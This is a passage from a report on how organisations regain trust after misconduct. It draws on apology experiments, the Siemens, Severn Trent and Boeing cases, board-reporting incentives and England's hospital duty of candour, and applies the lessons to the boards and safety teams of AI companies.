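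Bottom and colleagues conclude that an apology alone helped to a degree, but every player in their experiment received one. They compared the result with the game-theoretic prediction that nobody would cooperate, which people in such games rarely follow. Schweitzer's team did have a group that heard nothing, and there the apology added no reliable benefit. Bottom and colleagues also found that admitting fault worked better after short interactions and denial after longer ones, but only among players who had received an open-ended offer. The advantage of denial in the longer interactions could also have been due to chance, so this is weak evidence that a long-serving executive does better to deny fault.

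In *Understanding the effects of substantive responses on trust following a transgression* (2011), Dirks, Kim and colleagues report four experiments on penance, in which the offender accepts a loss, and regulation, in which new controls make a repeat less likely. Both could restore trust to the extent that people took them as evidence of repentance, and apologies worked the same way. In an earlier version of the research, presented at a conference in 2005, Dirks and colleagues found that people learned more from such signals after a lapse of competence than after a lapse of integrity. That fits the asymmetry in the apology experiments, since a dishonest person may also fake remorse.

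The same control may affect trust differently depending on why a company adopts it. An executive who volunteers to let outsiders inspect the company's test records may look sorry, while one who does so under a court order may only look defeated. The inspection could be equally good at catching the next false report in either case. A board should therefore judge a new control by what it would detect and consider any gain in trust separately.

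Controls can also stop trust from growing. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who used binding contracts credited the contract for their partner's good behaviour, and so learned little about the partner.

Compensation appears less effective in some later research on businesses. Kharouf and Lund (2019), in *An Empirical Examination Of Organisational Trust Recovery*, compared six responses to a breach of customers' trust, including compensation, excuses and silence, and found apology and denial the most effective. They note that customers may see compensation as an attempt to buy them back. They expected each response to suit only one type of violation, with compensation and apology suiting failures of competence and denial suiting failures of integrity, so their ranking doesn't show what a company should do after a particular breach. Customers can also leave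 more easily than directors or employees can.

### Siemens: stricter rules and uneasy staff

In November 2006, German police raided the headquarters of the engineering company Siemens. Investigators found more than €2.3 billion in suspicious payments, many of them bribes for foreign contracts, and traced the practice back over three decades. *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* (Eberl, Geiger and Aßländer, 2015) reconstructs how the company tried to regain trust. It relies mainly on 458 newspaper articles from 2004 to 2012, most of them German. Its other sources are interviews with only four current or former employees and one investigative journalist, two published interviews, and the company's internal newsletter.

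Siemens began with rules and monitoring, then changed its leaders. In the month of the raid it appointed an ombudsman and tightened its guidelines, and in January 2007 it made compliance part of performance appraisals and began anti-corruption training. By May it had chosen a new chairman and an outside chief executive, Peter Löscher, and was building a compliance department of almost 900 people. In September it issued a ten-page guideline on gifts and invitations. In January 2008 it took action against about 500 employees for past corruption, and in April it brought claims against former members of its executive board. In December 2008 it pleaded guilty in the United States and accepted an outside monitor, the former German finance minister Theo Waigel.

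The works council, which represents employees, called the new rules on gifts "totally impracticable" and considered legal action. Siemens began revising them within weeks. Eberl and colleagues list 13 rule changes between 2006 and 2012, at least six of which made earlier rules simpler, fewer or easier to follow. In 2010 the company put a former salesman in charge of compliance for the same reason.

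Outsiders' trust seems to have returned during 2008. Shareholder groups and commentators who had accused Siemens of hypocrisy began to praise the clean-up, and a sustainability index gave the company its top score for compliance in 2009. Employees' expressions of distrust faded from the press after mid-2008, but clear expressions of trust hardly ever replaced them. The few that appeared, from 2010 on, came mainly from top managers. Löscher, for instance, cited employees' purchases of company shares as proof of their trust.

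Eberl and colleagues argue that no rule can anticipate every situation, so people sometimes have to break a rule as written to serve its purpose. This is their explanation for why outsiders and employees respond differently to strict rules. Outsiders see a strict rule as a sign of serious intent, while employees have to work out whether they may buy a client a coffee, knowing that the company is punishing people. The researchers recommend rules that leave some room for judgement, and shared norms about when using it is acceptable.

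The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Newspapers tend to quote employees who complain, so the lack of reported complaints after 2008 could mean that staff trusted Siemens again or that reporters had moved on. Disciplining 500 people could have unsettled the workforce as much as any guideline on gifts. Siemens also treated its employees as suspects under the new rules, which makes it a poor comparison for some disputes in AI companies. If executives misled a safety team and the board then imposed stricter reporting rules on them, the rules would bind the people who broke trust and might well reassure the team.

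### Severn Trent: two boards, two responses

English water companies are local monopolies, and their regulator, Ofwat, sets their prices partly based on performance figures that the companies supply. Ofwat lacks the staff to audit them all, so it depends on the companies' honesty much as a part-time director depends on an executive's. Between 2000 and 2005, Severn Trent Water gave Ofwat false figures.

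*Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation* (Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey, 2014) examines trust repair at one organisation after a scandal. It draws on interviews with five senior managers, including the chief executive and the general counsel, and one senior trade union official. Half of the six had worked there before the scandal broke. The study also used 14 internal documents and 241 media reports, but did not include interviews with the regulator, customers or ordinary employees.

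In 2002 an employee warned his boss by email that meeting Ofwat's targets would mean being "economical with the truth". The boss signed off the false figures. In May 2004 another employee used the company's whistleblowing procedure to report that managers had told him to manipulate data on leaks and bad debts. The board told Ofwat about the allegations but publicly denied them. It gave the investigation to the auditors who had just approved the company's accounts, and had a senior finance manager oversee it. The company put the whistleblower through a disciplinary hearing led by one of the managers he had accused. Senior managers repeatedly reworked the auditors' report, and the board sent Ofwat only an edited summary. The whistleblower then went to a newspaper, which published his account in November 2004.

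Ofwat opened its own inquiry in January 2005, and a new chairman, chief executive and managing director took over at Severn Trent in February. A year later the new board learned that the customer relations department had been falsifying data too. This time the company agreed terms with Ofwat for an internal investigation and committed to disclosing everything it found. The investigators found that staff had kept one set of manuals for producing false figures and another to show inspectors. Severn Trent passed these documents to Ofwat immediately.

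In March 2006 Ofwat published its interim findings on the first case and ordered Severn Trent to cut customers' bills by £42 million. The company accepted the findings, apologised and offered refunds worth a further £10.6 million. It also tightened financial controls, spent £45 million on finding leaks and tied directors' performance to 20 published measures. Managers toured the company's sites and told staff, about 50 at a time, that the company was guilty. In 2008 it paid Ofwat a £35.8 million fine, then pleaded guilty to criminal charges and was fined about £2 million more. The judge had halved the second fine because of the early plea and the new managers' cooperation.

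Gillespie and colleagues judge that the company largely regained outsiders' trust. Between 2008 and 2010 it was in the top quarter of the industry on eight of nine comparable measures, up from three during the main years of the scandal. It went from last to first for customer service, and its industry named it utility of the year in 2009. The results for staff were mixed. Their engagement score rose by 6% in 2008–9 and then fell back to its level of two years earlier. Some employees blamed the whistleblower, and others doubted the new talk of ethics because they had heard managers say such things before. The company was also cutting 600 jobs.

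Some of these measures are evidence of good performance rather than of trust. The earliest figures in the comparison date from 2003, when the company was still lying to Ofwat, so any improvement on them is hard to interpret. Ofwat's decision to let Severn Trent investigate its own customer relations department is better evidence of trust, because Ofwat was again depending on the company for the facts. That happened before most of the reforms, so the new board's openness may have mattered more than the later controls. Ofwat's trust still had clear limits, since it passed the company's interim report to the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in England.

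### New rules, new managers or the passing of time

In both the laboratory and field studies, a lie told alongside or after the original breach made matters worse. Severn Trent's first board turned a dispute over figures into a criminal case partly by hiding what it knew. In the trust game, a promise won back many players' trust before they had seen any good conduct, as long as no lies had come first. But players who had received no promise later caught up, so good conduct was enough in the long run. Severn Trent's recovery is consistent with this, but its apologies came with refunds, disclosure and years of better service, so the case can't show how much the apologies helped on their own.

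The findings on deception seem to conflict. In the game, players whose partner had lied remained wary, but regulators, investors and customers came to trust two companies that had lied for years. The difference may be that the players were still dealing with the person who had deceived them. Severn Trent had replaced its top managers, and a Siemens executive, Nicolas von Rosty, told Human Resources Online's *HR Chronicles* that Siemens had replaced most of its top leaders. Neither case shows people regaining trust in a leader who had lied to them. A board or safety team that keeps working with an executive who deceived it is closer to the players' position.

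New managers also find it easier to be candid. Ms Ballou's apology for cheating confirmed her own guilt, whereas Severn Trent's new chief executive could apologise without reservation because he was confirming his predecessors' guilt. In its statements, the company repeatedly attributed the failures to a "previous regime". Gillespie and colleagues treat the two boards as a rare direct comparison of defensiveness and openness. But the boards differed in what they had to lose, and the second was already under criminal investigation when it chose to be open. The general counsel told the researchers that the company expected to be "slam-dunked" if it held anything back.

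Neither field study followed a similar company that had kept its managers or left its rules alone, so some of the recovery may be due to time, as anger fades and newspapers move on to other scandals. One experienced Severn Trent employee observed that "people forget quickly". The Severn Trent study could have tested this better by comparing the company with Southern and Thames, two other water companies that reported dubious figures in the same period. Gillespie and colleagues mention that Ofwat fined Severn Trent proportionately less than other companies for similar abuses. That could be a reward for its openness, but the abuses may also have differed in seriousness.

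The Siemens case is another reason not to take outsiders' renewed trust as proof of reform, because the company's written rules had also reassured outsiders before the scandal. In 2005, while Siemens was still paying bribes, an ethical investment research service described it as a model of best practice for its ethical standards and anti-corruption programmes. After the raid, the head of an anti-corruption initiative that had worked with Siemens said many people had warned him it was "all window dressing".

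## Boeing and the problem of what directors are told

Boeing had no rule requiring anyone to tell its directors whether its airliners were safe, whereas Siemens had rules against bribery that many of its managers ignored. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX jets crashed, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software Boeing had added to the flight controls repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor was giving false readings. Some people at Boeing had worried about the software before the first crash, but the company had no reliable way to get such worries to the board.

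### What the board lacked

Boeing shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. In September 2021 the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, let the main claims against the directors go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true. The shareholders had obtained board minutes and internal emails to support their allegations, but the case settled before a trial could test them.

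Zurn's decision describes three gaps. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee, which handled risk, concentrated on financial risk. Safety had no regular slot on the board's agenda. No rule required managers to report safety problems to the directors, who heard about safety only when managers chose to mention it, and then heard mostly good news. Boeing's internal safety reviews went no higher than management, and employees had no channel for taking safety complaints to the board.

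Little changed after the first crash. Managers told the directors that the 737 MAX was safe, and the board accepted this without investigating it independently. After the second crash, the director David Calhoun, who later became chief executive, told journalists that the board had met very quickly after the first one and had considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn accepted, for the purposes of her ruling, that these statements were false. She treated them as a sign that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

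### The duty to set up reporting

Zurn applied a duty named after Caremark, a healthcare company whose shareholders sued its directors in the 1990s. Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of the company's main risks, and then to monitor what it reports. They can breach this duty by having no such system or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. Zurn found that Boeing's shareholders had a case on both grounds, with the first crash as the ignored warning.

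Shareholders rarely win such cases because they must show bad faith, and poor oversight alone doesn't prove it. The closest precedent was a 2019 ruling by Delaware's Supreme Court about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. Blue Bell's board had no committee or regular process for food safety, which the court considered critical to a company that makes only food. *Boeing*, a commentary by lawyers (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), places the Boeing ruling in a series of recent cases in which the court found that independent directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster.

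OpenAI and Anthropic are also Delaware companies, so their directors owe the same duty, regardless of what newer AI-specific laws add. But that duty sets a low standard. A board that sets up a safety committee, meets regularly and looks at a slide reading "evaluations complete" has probably made the required effort, even if the slide is false.

Boeing's directors agreed in November 2021 to settle for $237.5 million. *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, calls this the largest cash settlement of a Caremark claim in a Delaware court. The directors were fully insured, according to ISS, which advises investors, so their insurers paid Boeing the whole sum. The settlement therefore did little to warn other boards.

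The settlement also changed how safety information should reach the board. Boeing agreed to:

- require its chief aerospace safety officer and its chief compliance officer to report to the board's Aerospace Safety Committee, which it had created after the crashes;
- add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors;
- separate the jobs of chief executive and board chair in its bylaws;
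- run a five-year ombudsperson programme, through which employees could raise safety concerns.

The ombudsperson was to be a neutral third party for staff who feared retaliation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement*. However, the ombudsperson would report to the chief aerospace safety officer, an executive, rather than to the board. An employee would have reason to hesitate before raising a complaint about that executive's decisions.

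### Why a stricter board may be told less

Requiring reports would be less important if executives volunteered bad news. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, explains why they may not. In its model, directors both advise the chief executive and supervise his or her decisions, and they need the same information for both jobs. A chief executive who shares it gets better advice but also makes it easier for the directors to intervene. More independent directors are more likely to intervene, so the chief executive is less willing to share information with them. The paper concludes that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

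As a simplified example of this trade-off, suppose an executive knows of a fault that the directors don't. If the executive reports it, the directors' advice is worth 10, measured in whatever the executive cares about. But with probability *p* the directors will also interfere, for instance by delaying the product, and the executive loses 30. Staying silent is worth 0, since the directors can't act on a fault they haven't heard of. Reporting is worth 10 − 30*p*, so a self-interested executive reports only if *p* is at most one third.

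A board that interferes in 30% of cases therefore hears about every fault and acts on 30% of them, while one that would interfere in half of cases acts on none because it hears about none. With this executive, the board that acts on the most faults interferes exactly a third of the time. Even that board protects passengers poorly if most of the faults are serious.

The directors can raise the threshold without becoming more lenient about the product. If they promise not to punish an executive for bringing bad news, and this reduces the executive's loss from interference from 30 to 15, the executive will report as long as *p* is at most two thirds. More useful advice also raises the threshold, which is again two thirds if the advice is worth 20 and the loss from interference is 30.

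Boeing doesn't fit the simplest version of this theory. Nothing in Zurn's account suggests that managers kept quiet about safety because they feared strict directors. The directors seem to have been friendly, and they still heard little. One possible reason is that they had little advice to offer. Bloomberg Law describes the shortage of directors with aerospace or safety backgrounds as a shortcoming while regulators were certifying the 737 MAX. If advice is worth only 1 in the example, the executive stays silent unless the chance of interference is below about 3%. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked. An executive with 20 items for a board meeting may leave out aircraft safety without weighing whether to hide it.

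### What a reporting rule changes

A rule that requires the executive to report the fault makes silence risky. Suppose the directors would discover a hidden fault a quarter of the time and would then impose a penalty worth 80 to the executive. The expected penalty for silence is 20. An executive who is certain the directors will interfere also loses 20 (30 − 10) by reporting, so the rule is just strong enough to make reporting worthwhile however strict the board is. The directors can therefore be willing to act on faults and still be told about them.

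The executive can also comply formally but soften the facts. An engineer's warning that a single sensor failure could bring down an aircraft may reach the board as a "known sensor issue under review". Suppose the board would interfere 90% of the time after a full report but only 20% of the time after a softened one. The directors' advice on the softened version is worth only 4, because they are advising on a milder problem. The table shows what each choice is worth to the executive.

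| Choice | Value of advice | Expected cost of interference | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with no rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence, under the rule | 0 | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Full report | 10 | 27 | 0 | −17 |
| Softened report | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

With a rule, the executive softens the report instead of saying nothing, and the directors may feel better informed than they are. A full report would be the executive's best choice only if the expected penalty for softening were more than 15. But softening is hard to prove, since the executive can say the wording reflected an honest judgement. If the directors could prove it only one time in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 150, five times the loss from interference that the executive is trying to avoid.

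A second source of information can also remove the executive's reason to stay silent, without a penalty. Suppose the executive says nothing, but a safety officer would tell the directors about the fault two times in three, and the directors are certain to interfere if they hear of it. The executive then loses 20 on average by staying silent, the same as by reporting. Softening the report also becomes riskier, because the directors can compare it with the officer's account. This is a good argument for the settlement's requirement that Boeing's safety chief report to a board committee, and for letting the head of an AI company's safety team do the same. It works only if the safety officer is independent of the executive. A safety chief whose pay and promotion depend on the chief executive may soften the facts in the same way.

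The numbers in this example are invented, and real executives also care about their reputation, the law and whether people die. Some would report a dangerous fault whatever the consequences for themselves. Directors don't know in advance whether their own executives would, so a reporting rule is useful even if most executives would have been candid without it.

### Directors who think they are alone

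Even accurate information achieves little if worried directors keep quiet. *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (James Westphal and Michael Bednar, 2005) examines why boards of struggling companies often stick with a failing strategy. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately object to something, but each wrongly believes that the others accept it.

Westphal and Bednar surveyed outside directors, who are not executives of the company, at more than 200 midsized U.S. public companies. When a company was performing badly, these directors tended to underestimate how many of their colleagues shared their concerns about its strategy. That made them less likely to raise those concerns in a meeting, and the company was then less likely to change its strategy.

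If five of seven directors doubt a safety report but all five wait for someone else to object, each sees six calm colleagues and takes this as evidence that the report is fine, which makes each less likely to object. In the experiment by Kim, Cooper and colleagues, students judged Ms Ballou more harshly after discussing her, largely because of the arguments they heard. A board doesn't get that effect if nobody makes the first argument.

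An article about this research in the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a group called PEERS, whose board was drifting into something unlawful. When one member finally objected, several others quickly agreed with her, but the conflict that followed was the beginning of the end for the group. Directors may therefore have good reasons to keep quiet even when they correctly guess that others agree with them.

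A chair can easily reduce the problem, for example by asking each director to write down their largest concern before the discussion starts, or by holding part of each meeting without management. Neither measure helps if the directors have no concerns because they have seen only good news. The survey was about business strategy, where directors can see poor results for themselves. A safety fault may produce no visible result until an accident, so a worried director has less evidence and may find it even harder to speak first.

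### When checking people makes them do less

Rules and inspections could also damage the goodwill that makes people volunteer information. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006). One player, the agent, starts with 120 points and decides how many to give up for the other player, the principal, who receives two points for each one. Before the agent decides, the principal can require a minimum contribution or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give only what is required, so a principal who expects selfishness should always require the minimum.

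Most agents gave less when the principal had chosen to control them. With a minimum of 5 points, they gave about 12 on average, compared with about 25 when the principal left them free. A minimum of 10 also lowered the average, but by less. A minimum of 20 made little difference, with an average of about 25 points with control and 27 without. It forced the least generous agents to give more, which roughly offset what the others held back. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the control as a sign of distrust. An earlier version of the paper, *Distrust* (2004), reports that most principals left the agents free.

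Later attempts to repeat the experiment found much weaker effects. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010), a working paper with a confusingly similar title, reports three repetitions of the low and medium minimums with 364 students. The results largely conflicted with the original ones. Agents usually held something back when controlled, but not much. The published version, by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012), added a fourth repetition and reached the same conclusion. A board should therefore not reject a useful check just because it might offend someone.

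It also matters who imposes the control. In another version of Falk and Kosfeld's game, the experimenters set the minimum themselves, and agents gave more than when a principal chose the same minimum. An executive may likewise resent a reporting requirement that directors adopt the week after an argument, but accept one that has applied to every executive since before any of them joined. If so, boards would do best to write their reporting rules before they distrust anyone. This extrapolates from a game about generosity in which nobody had anything to hide. An executive who is hiding a fault has a stronger reason to dislike a reporting rule than resentment at being distrusted.

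### What Boeing's staff said in 2024

Boeing's board now had a safety committee, a safety chief obliged to report to it and more directors who understood aircraft. But the safety chief can pass on only what employees are willing to tell them. An expert panel examined whether employees were willing to raise safety concerns, as part of a review for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. Congress had ordered the review in 2020, as Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

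The FAA lets Boeing choose some of its own employees to check designs and aircraft on the regulator's behalf. These employees, called unit members, are in a similar position to an AI company's safety team, because the company that pays them wants them to approve its work. The panel started work in March 2023. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews at six company sites. Its final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024, nearly five years after the second crash.

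The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company over safety. Employees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would keep communication open and protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised how unit members were managed, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with or punish them. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and furlough rankings. The panel concluded that this affected how well unit members could do their work for the regulator.

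Boeing's formal procedures looked much better, and the panel found that they matched the international and American frameworks for managing safety. But the procedures were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees, and people at all levels of the company were unaware of its safety measures or had trouble telling them apart. *FAA finds Boeing culture included safety 'gaps,' fear of retaliation* (Isidore and Wallace, 2024) reports that the panel found no "objective evidence" of a commitment to safety that matched Boeing's claims. A director who checked only whether the company had the right procedures would have missed most of these problems.

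The panel's evidence covers what employees believed and what managers could do to them, but not how many employees managers had punished. Employees decide whether to report a fault based on those beliefs, so fear can block information even if retaliation is rare. The panel also had no comparable review from before the crashes, so it couldn't measure how far trust had fallen or recovered. Some of the reforms may have helped, but not enough.

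The panel made 53 recommendations and gave Boeing six months to produce a plan for carrying them out. A speaker at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing said that the FAA's administrator had cut that to 90 days and that interference with unit members was still happening. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all the recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

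### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

The FAA's conduct in 2025 suggests that it had regained some trust in Boeing, but not much. It had stopped letting the company issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX jets in 2019 and for new 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing do so again for some aircraft, with the company and the regulator issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. By this report's test, that is real evidence of recovery, because the FAA chose to rely on Boeing's word again. The alternate weeks also gave FAA inspectors a regular chance to check whether that trust was warranted.

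In the same month, the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had already decided didn't meet the required standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The allegation suggests that the fear the expert panel had described had a basis in what managers did. But the alleged pressure took place while the panel was still at work, so it isn't evidence of whether Boeing's response to the panel succeeded.

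By November 2026, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, was describing the problem much as the panel had. Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026) reports his speech to an aviation safety conference in Montreal. He said managers who rely only on dashboards and reports can lose touch, because difficult information usually comes out first on the factory floor. He added that employees would keep coming forward if they felt the company had listened to them, respected them and, above all, protected them.

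Ruhmann's description of what staff need is sensible, but it comes from an executive and is not evidence that they have it. Boeing was also raising production of the 737 MAX, which gives managers a reason to resent delays. The day before he spoke, Boeing's commercial aircraft division had said it would cut 5% of its workforce. An employee deciding whether to report a fault that week would have had to consider whether reporting it could affect who lost their job.

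## The duty of candour in English health care

Since 2014, hospitals in England have had to tell patients and apologise when treatment goes seriously wrong. This *duty of candour* resembles the reporting rule that Boeing's board lacked, except that the reports go to patients rather than directors. The government introduced it after the scandal at Mid Staffordshire, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust where patients had suffered serious neglect. In 2024 the government asked patients, families and staff how the duty was working, and their answers are useful evidence on whether a law can make organisations honest about their failures.

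### What a provider must tell the patient

According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2015), the duty took effect on 27 November 2014, following a version written into NHS contracts in 2013. The duty first applied only to NHS bodies, but now applies to every provider registered with the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England.

CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers* reproduces the legal text. The duty begins when a provider becomes aware of a "notifiable safety incident", which is an unintended or unexpected incident during care that, in a health professional's reasonable opinion, reaches a threshold of harm. For an NHS body, an incident meets the threshold if it has led or could lead to death, severe or moderate harm, or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days. Moderate harm is significant but temporary harm that requires, for example,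 an unplanned return to surgery. The list for other providers is different and mostly covers harm that has already happened.

The provider must then tell the patient in person, as soon as reasonably practicable. If the patient has died or cannot make decisions about their care, it must tell whoever lawfully acts for them. It has to:

- give an account of all the facts it knows, true to the best of its knowledge;
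- explain what further enquiries it thinks are appropriate;
- apologise, and offer reasonable support;
- follow up in writing with the same facts, the results of any enquiries and another apology.

The law defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret, so a hospital can apologise without admitting guilt. Ms Ballou's apology was probably so costly because she admitted guilt.

The legal duty falls on the organisation. Doctors and nurses have a separate professional duty to be open with patients, which their own regulators enforce. But an organisation can tell a patient only what it knows, so the legal duty depends on a doctor or nurse reporting the incident internally. If the organisation breaches the duty, the CQC can impose conditions, fine it, cancel its registration or prosecute it without a prior warning.

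A duty like this would not apply if an AI company skipped a safety test and nobody was harmed. Directors overseeing AI models need to hear about such failures before anyone gets hurt, so a duty for AI companies would need a lower threshold than the one for English hospitals.

### What patients and staff reported

The most detailed evidence on the duty is in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024). The department received 261 responses between April and June 2024: 94 from health and care professionals, 54 from organisations, 48 from patients or service users, 31 from family members and 34 from other individuals. Of all respondents, 40% thought the duty's purpose was clear and well understood, and 23% thought providers complied correctly when an incident occurred. The table shows how many in each of the four main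 groups agreed with five statements.

| Statement | Professionals | Organisations | Patients | Family members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know and understand the duty | 25% | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| Incidents are correctly categorised and recorded | 31% | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| Providers comply correctly when an incident occurs | 39% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| Providers have adequate systems and senior accountability | 38% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
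| The CQC has enforced the duty adequately | 23% | 16% | 2% | 3% |

The last row of the department's table gives 14% for patients, but the figures there match the average for all respondents, so the 2% in the department's text is probably right.

These figures are not compliance rates, because people chose whether to respond, and those whom a hospital had treated badly had the most reason to. The NHS also has hundreds of millions of contacts with patients every year, and many respondents apparently confused the organisation's duty with the professional duty. The professionals' answers are harder to dismiss because the professionals were partly judging their own workplaces, and fewer than two in five of them said that providers complied correctly.

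Professionals were more pessimistic about how providers record incidents, and 40% said providers don't do it correctly. An incident that nobody classifies as notifiable never triggers the duty, so a hospital can follow the procedure in every recorded case and still leave many patients uninformed. The threshold is open to interpretation, and respondents disagreed about what counts as moderate harm and whether a known but unlikely complication is "unexpected". Like the executive who softens a report to the board, a doctor who describes an incident mildly may be hiding something or making an honest judgement.

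Some respondents described the duty as a box-ticking exercise in which providers sent impersonal template letters. Such a letter can meet every legal requirement. Among patients, 94% disagreed that providers engaged with them meaningfully and compassionately, compared with 27% of professionals. Patients may be dissatisfied partly because the apology is compulsory. In the experiments by Dirks and colleagues, a response restored trust to the extent that people saw it as repentance, but a hospital has to send the same letter whether or not it is sorry. The patient still learns what happened, which may matter more than whether the apology is sincere.

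Fear of blame was another common theme. One professional described colleagues who felt that completing the paperwork meant declaring their own guilt, despite assurances that it did not, and who passed it around until after the deadline. Other respondents described staff who tried to be open without senior managers' support and feared that nobody would protect them if managers saw them as whistleblowers. One relative alleged that leaders wrongly told staff that disclosure would admit liability, and that providers denied incidents until they had seen the family's evidence. In the tax-return experiments, denial worked best when no proof emerged, which suggests why providers might be tempted to deny incidents.

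The duty may still have done some good. Capsticks' *Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour* (2021) quotes the CQC's chief inspector of hospitals, Ted Baker, as saying that there had been good progress, but that candour could not be "a simple matter of compliance". The call for evidence had no comparable answers from before 2014, so patients may now hear the truth more often than they did then.

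### Why more reports can mean less harm

Counts of reported errors can mislead as a measure of whether a hospital has become safer. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, the management researcher Amy Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units. She expected units with better leaders and working relationships to have fewer drug errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. The pattern became slightly stronger when she allowed for how ill the patients were.

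Edmondson reasoned that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. A second researcher, who had seen neither her survey results nor the error rates, then interviewed nurses and watched each unit at work for a couple of days. He found that the units differed greatly in how openly people discussed mistakes, mostly because of the nurse managers. In the more open units, managers talked about their own mistakes with staff, according to Harvard Magazine. In another unit, a nurse said that people who made mistakes "get put on trial."

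A count of error reports can be badly misleading. Suppose a unit makes 40 errors a month and its frightened staff report 20% of them, which gives 8 reports. A new manager makes reporting safer, so staff report 60%, and the unit learns enough from those reports to cut its errors to 30 a month. Monthly reports more than double to 18, while errors fall by a quarter. But the unit would also have produced 18 reports if staff had kept reporting 20% and errors had risen to 90.

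An overseer therefore needs a second measure that depends less on people's willingness to report. A hospital can check a random sample of patient records, and an AI company's board can have someone search a sample of test logs for incidents and see what share of them staff had reported. If that share rises, more reports probably mean more candour. Even outside checks may depend partly on candour. Trained investigators collected the error figures in Edmondson's study, and they still seem to have found fewer errors where staff were afraid to talk.

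Eight units are too few to settle the question, and nobody knew how many errors each had made. The well-led units might have made more mistakes for some reason the study didn't measure. An executive could also misuse the finding by presenting every rise in incidents as a sign of a healthy culture. A board is probably more tempted to make the opposite mistake and treat a falling count as good news. If directors reward managers for a lower count, they may give them a reason to discourage reports.

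### Feeling safe enough to speak

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) reports a later study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. It defines psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking, meaning that the team won't embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up. Psychological safety includes trust between individuals but describes the team as a whole. It also differs from closeness, because members of a close-knit team may be reluctant to disagree.

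Teams with more psychological safety did more of what Edmondson calls learning behaviour, such as asking for help, seeking feedback and discussing errors. Teams that did more of this performed better, and her analysis suggested that learning behaviour explained the link between psychological safety and performance. The results are correlations from one company, so success may also have made some teams feel safer.

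Edmondson had expected people to reveal errors if they felt safe and believed their team could use the information. But once she accounted for psychological safety, a team's confidence in its own abilities had no separate association with learning behaviour. This is only weak evidence that people will speak up even when they expect nothing to be done, because confidence in a team's abilities differs from confidence that senior managers will respond.

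The differences between hospital units also suggest that a board can't rely on a company-wide average. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the effect occurs within small work groups, typically of four to 20 people. An AI company could have one safety team that reports every odd result and another that reports almost none, and its directors might worry about the first team when they should worry about the second.

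### Telling, protecting and acting

To learn from an error, a hospital needs more than a duty to tell. The person who knows about the error needs protection from punishment for revealing it, and someone who hears about it must be able and willing to act.

England had a duty of candour, but its threshold was vague and many staff didn't understand it. The clearest gap was the lack of any provision in the regulation to protect a nurse who reports an incident. British employment law protects whistleblowers, but respondents to the Department of Health and Social Care still described fear of blame and retaliation. As at Boeing, that fear can keep people quiet even if retaliation is rare.

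Action was also weak, because legal powers were little used. The CQC could fine or prosecute providers, but 52% of respondents thought its enforcement had been inadequate, and many had seen little or no sign of sanctions. Some acknowledged that the CQC might have acted without their hearing about it. Professionals working for providers said they rarely had opportunities to learn from incidents across organisations, and both staff and families complained of a lack of accountability at senior levels.

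These gaps call for different remedies. More training can help a nurse who doesn't know the rule, but it won't reassure one who expects punishment. A larger penalty for silence won't do much if the nurse thinks the incident is unlikely to come to light. Protecting staff achieves little if their reports go to a manager who ignores them. Severn Trent's whistleblower used a formal procedure and got neither protection nor an honest investigation. Directors of an AI company could check each of these points separately, including what protection the law and company policy give their staff.

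### The Hillsborough Law

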